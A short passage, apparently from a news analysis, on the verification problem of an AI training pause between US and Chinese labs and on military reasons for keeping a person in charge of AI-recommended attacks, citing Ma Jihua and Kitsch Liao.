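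For a pause in AI training, the loss could be larger. An American laboratory that stopped while a Chinese one secretly continued would fall behind, and Ma Jihua expects the Americans to be the ones who secretly continue. Anyone who proposes an unverified pause has to explain why the honest side would not regret complying.

An honest party gives up less under the Shenzhen understanding, but it still gives up something. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A commander who waits for a person to approve an attack could lose time against one who does not. Liao also warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever AI recommends, and that its mistakes will kill people. An army that takes this warning seriously has a reason to keep a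 person in charge even if it suspects that the other side does not.
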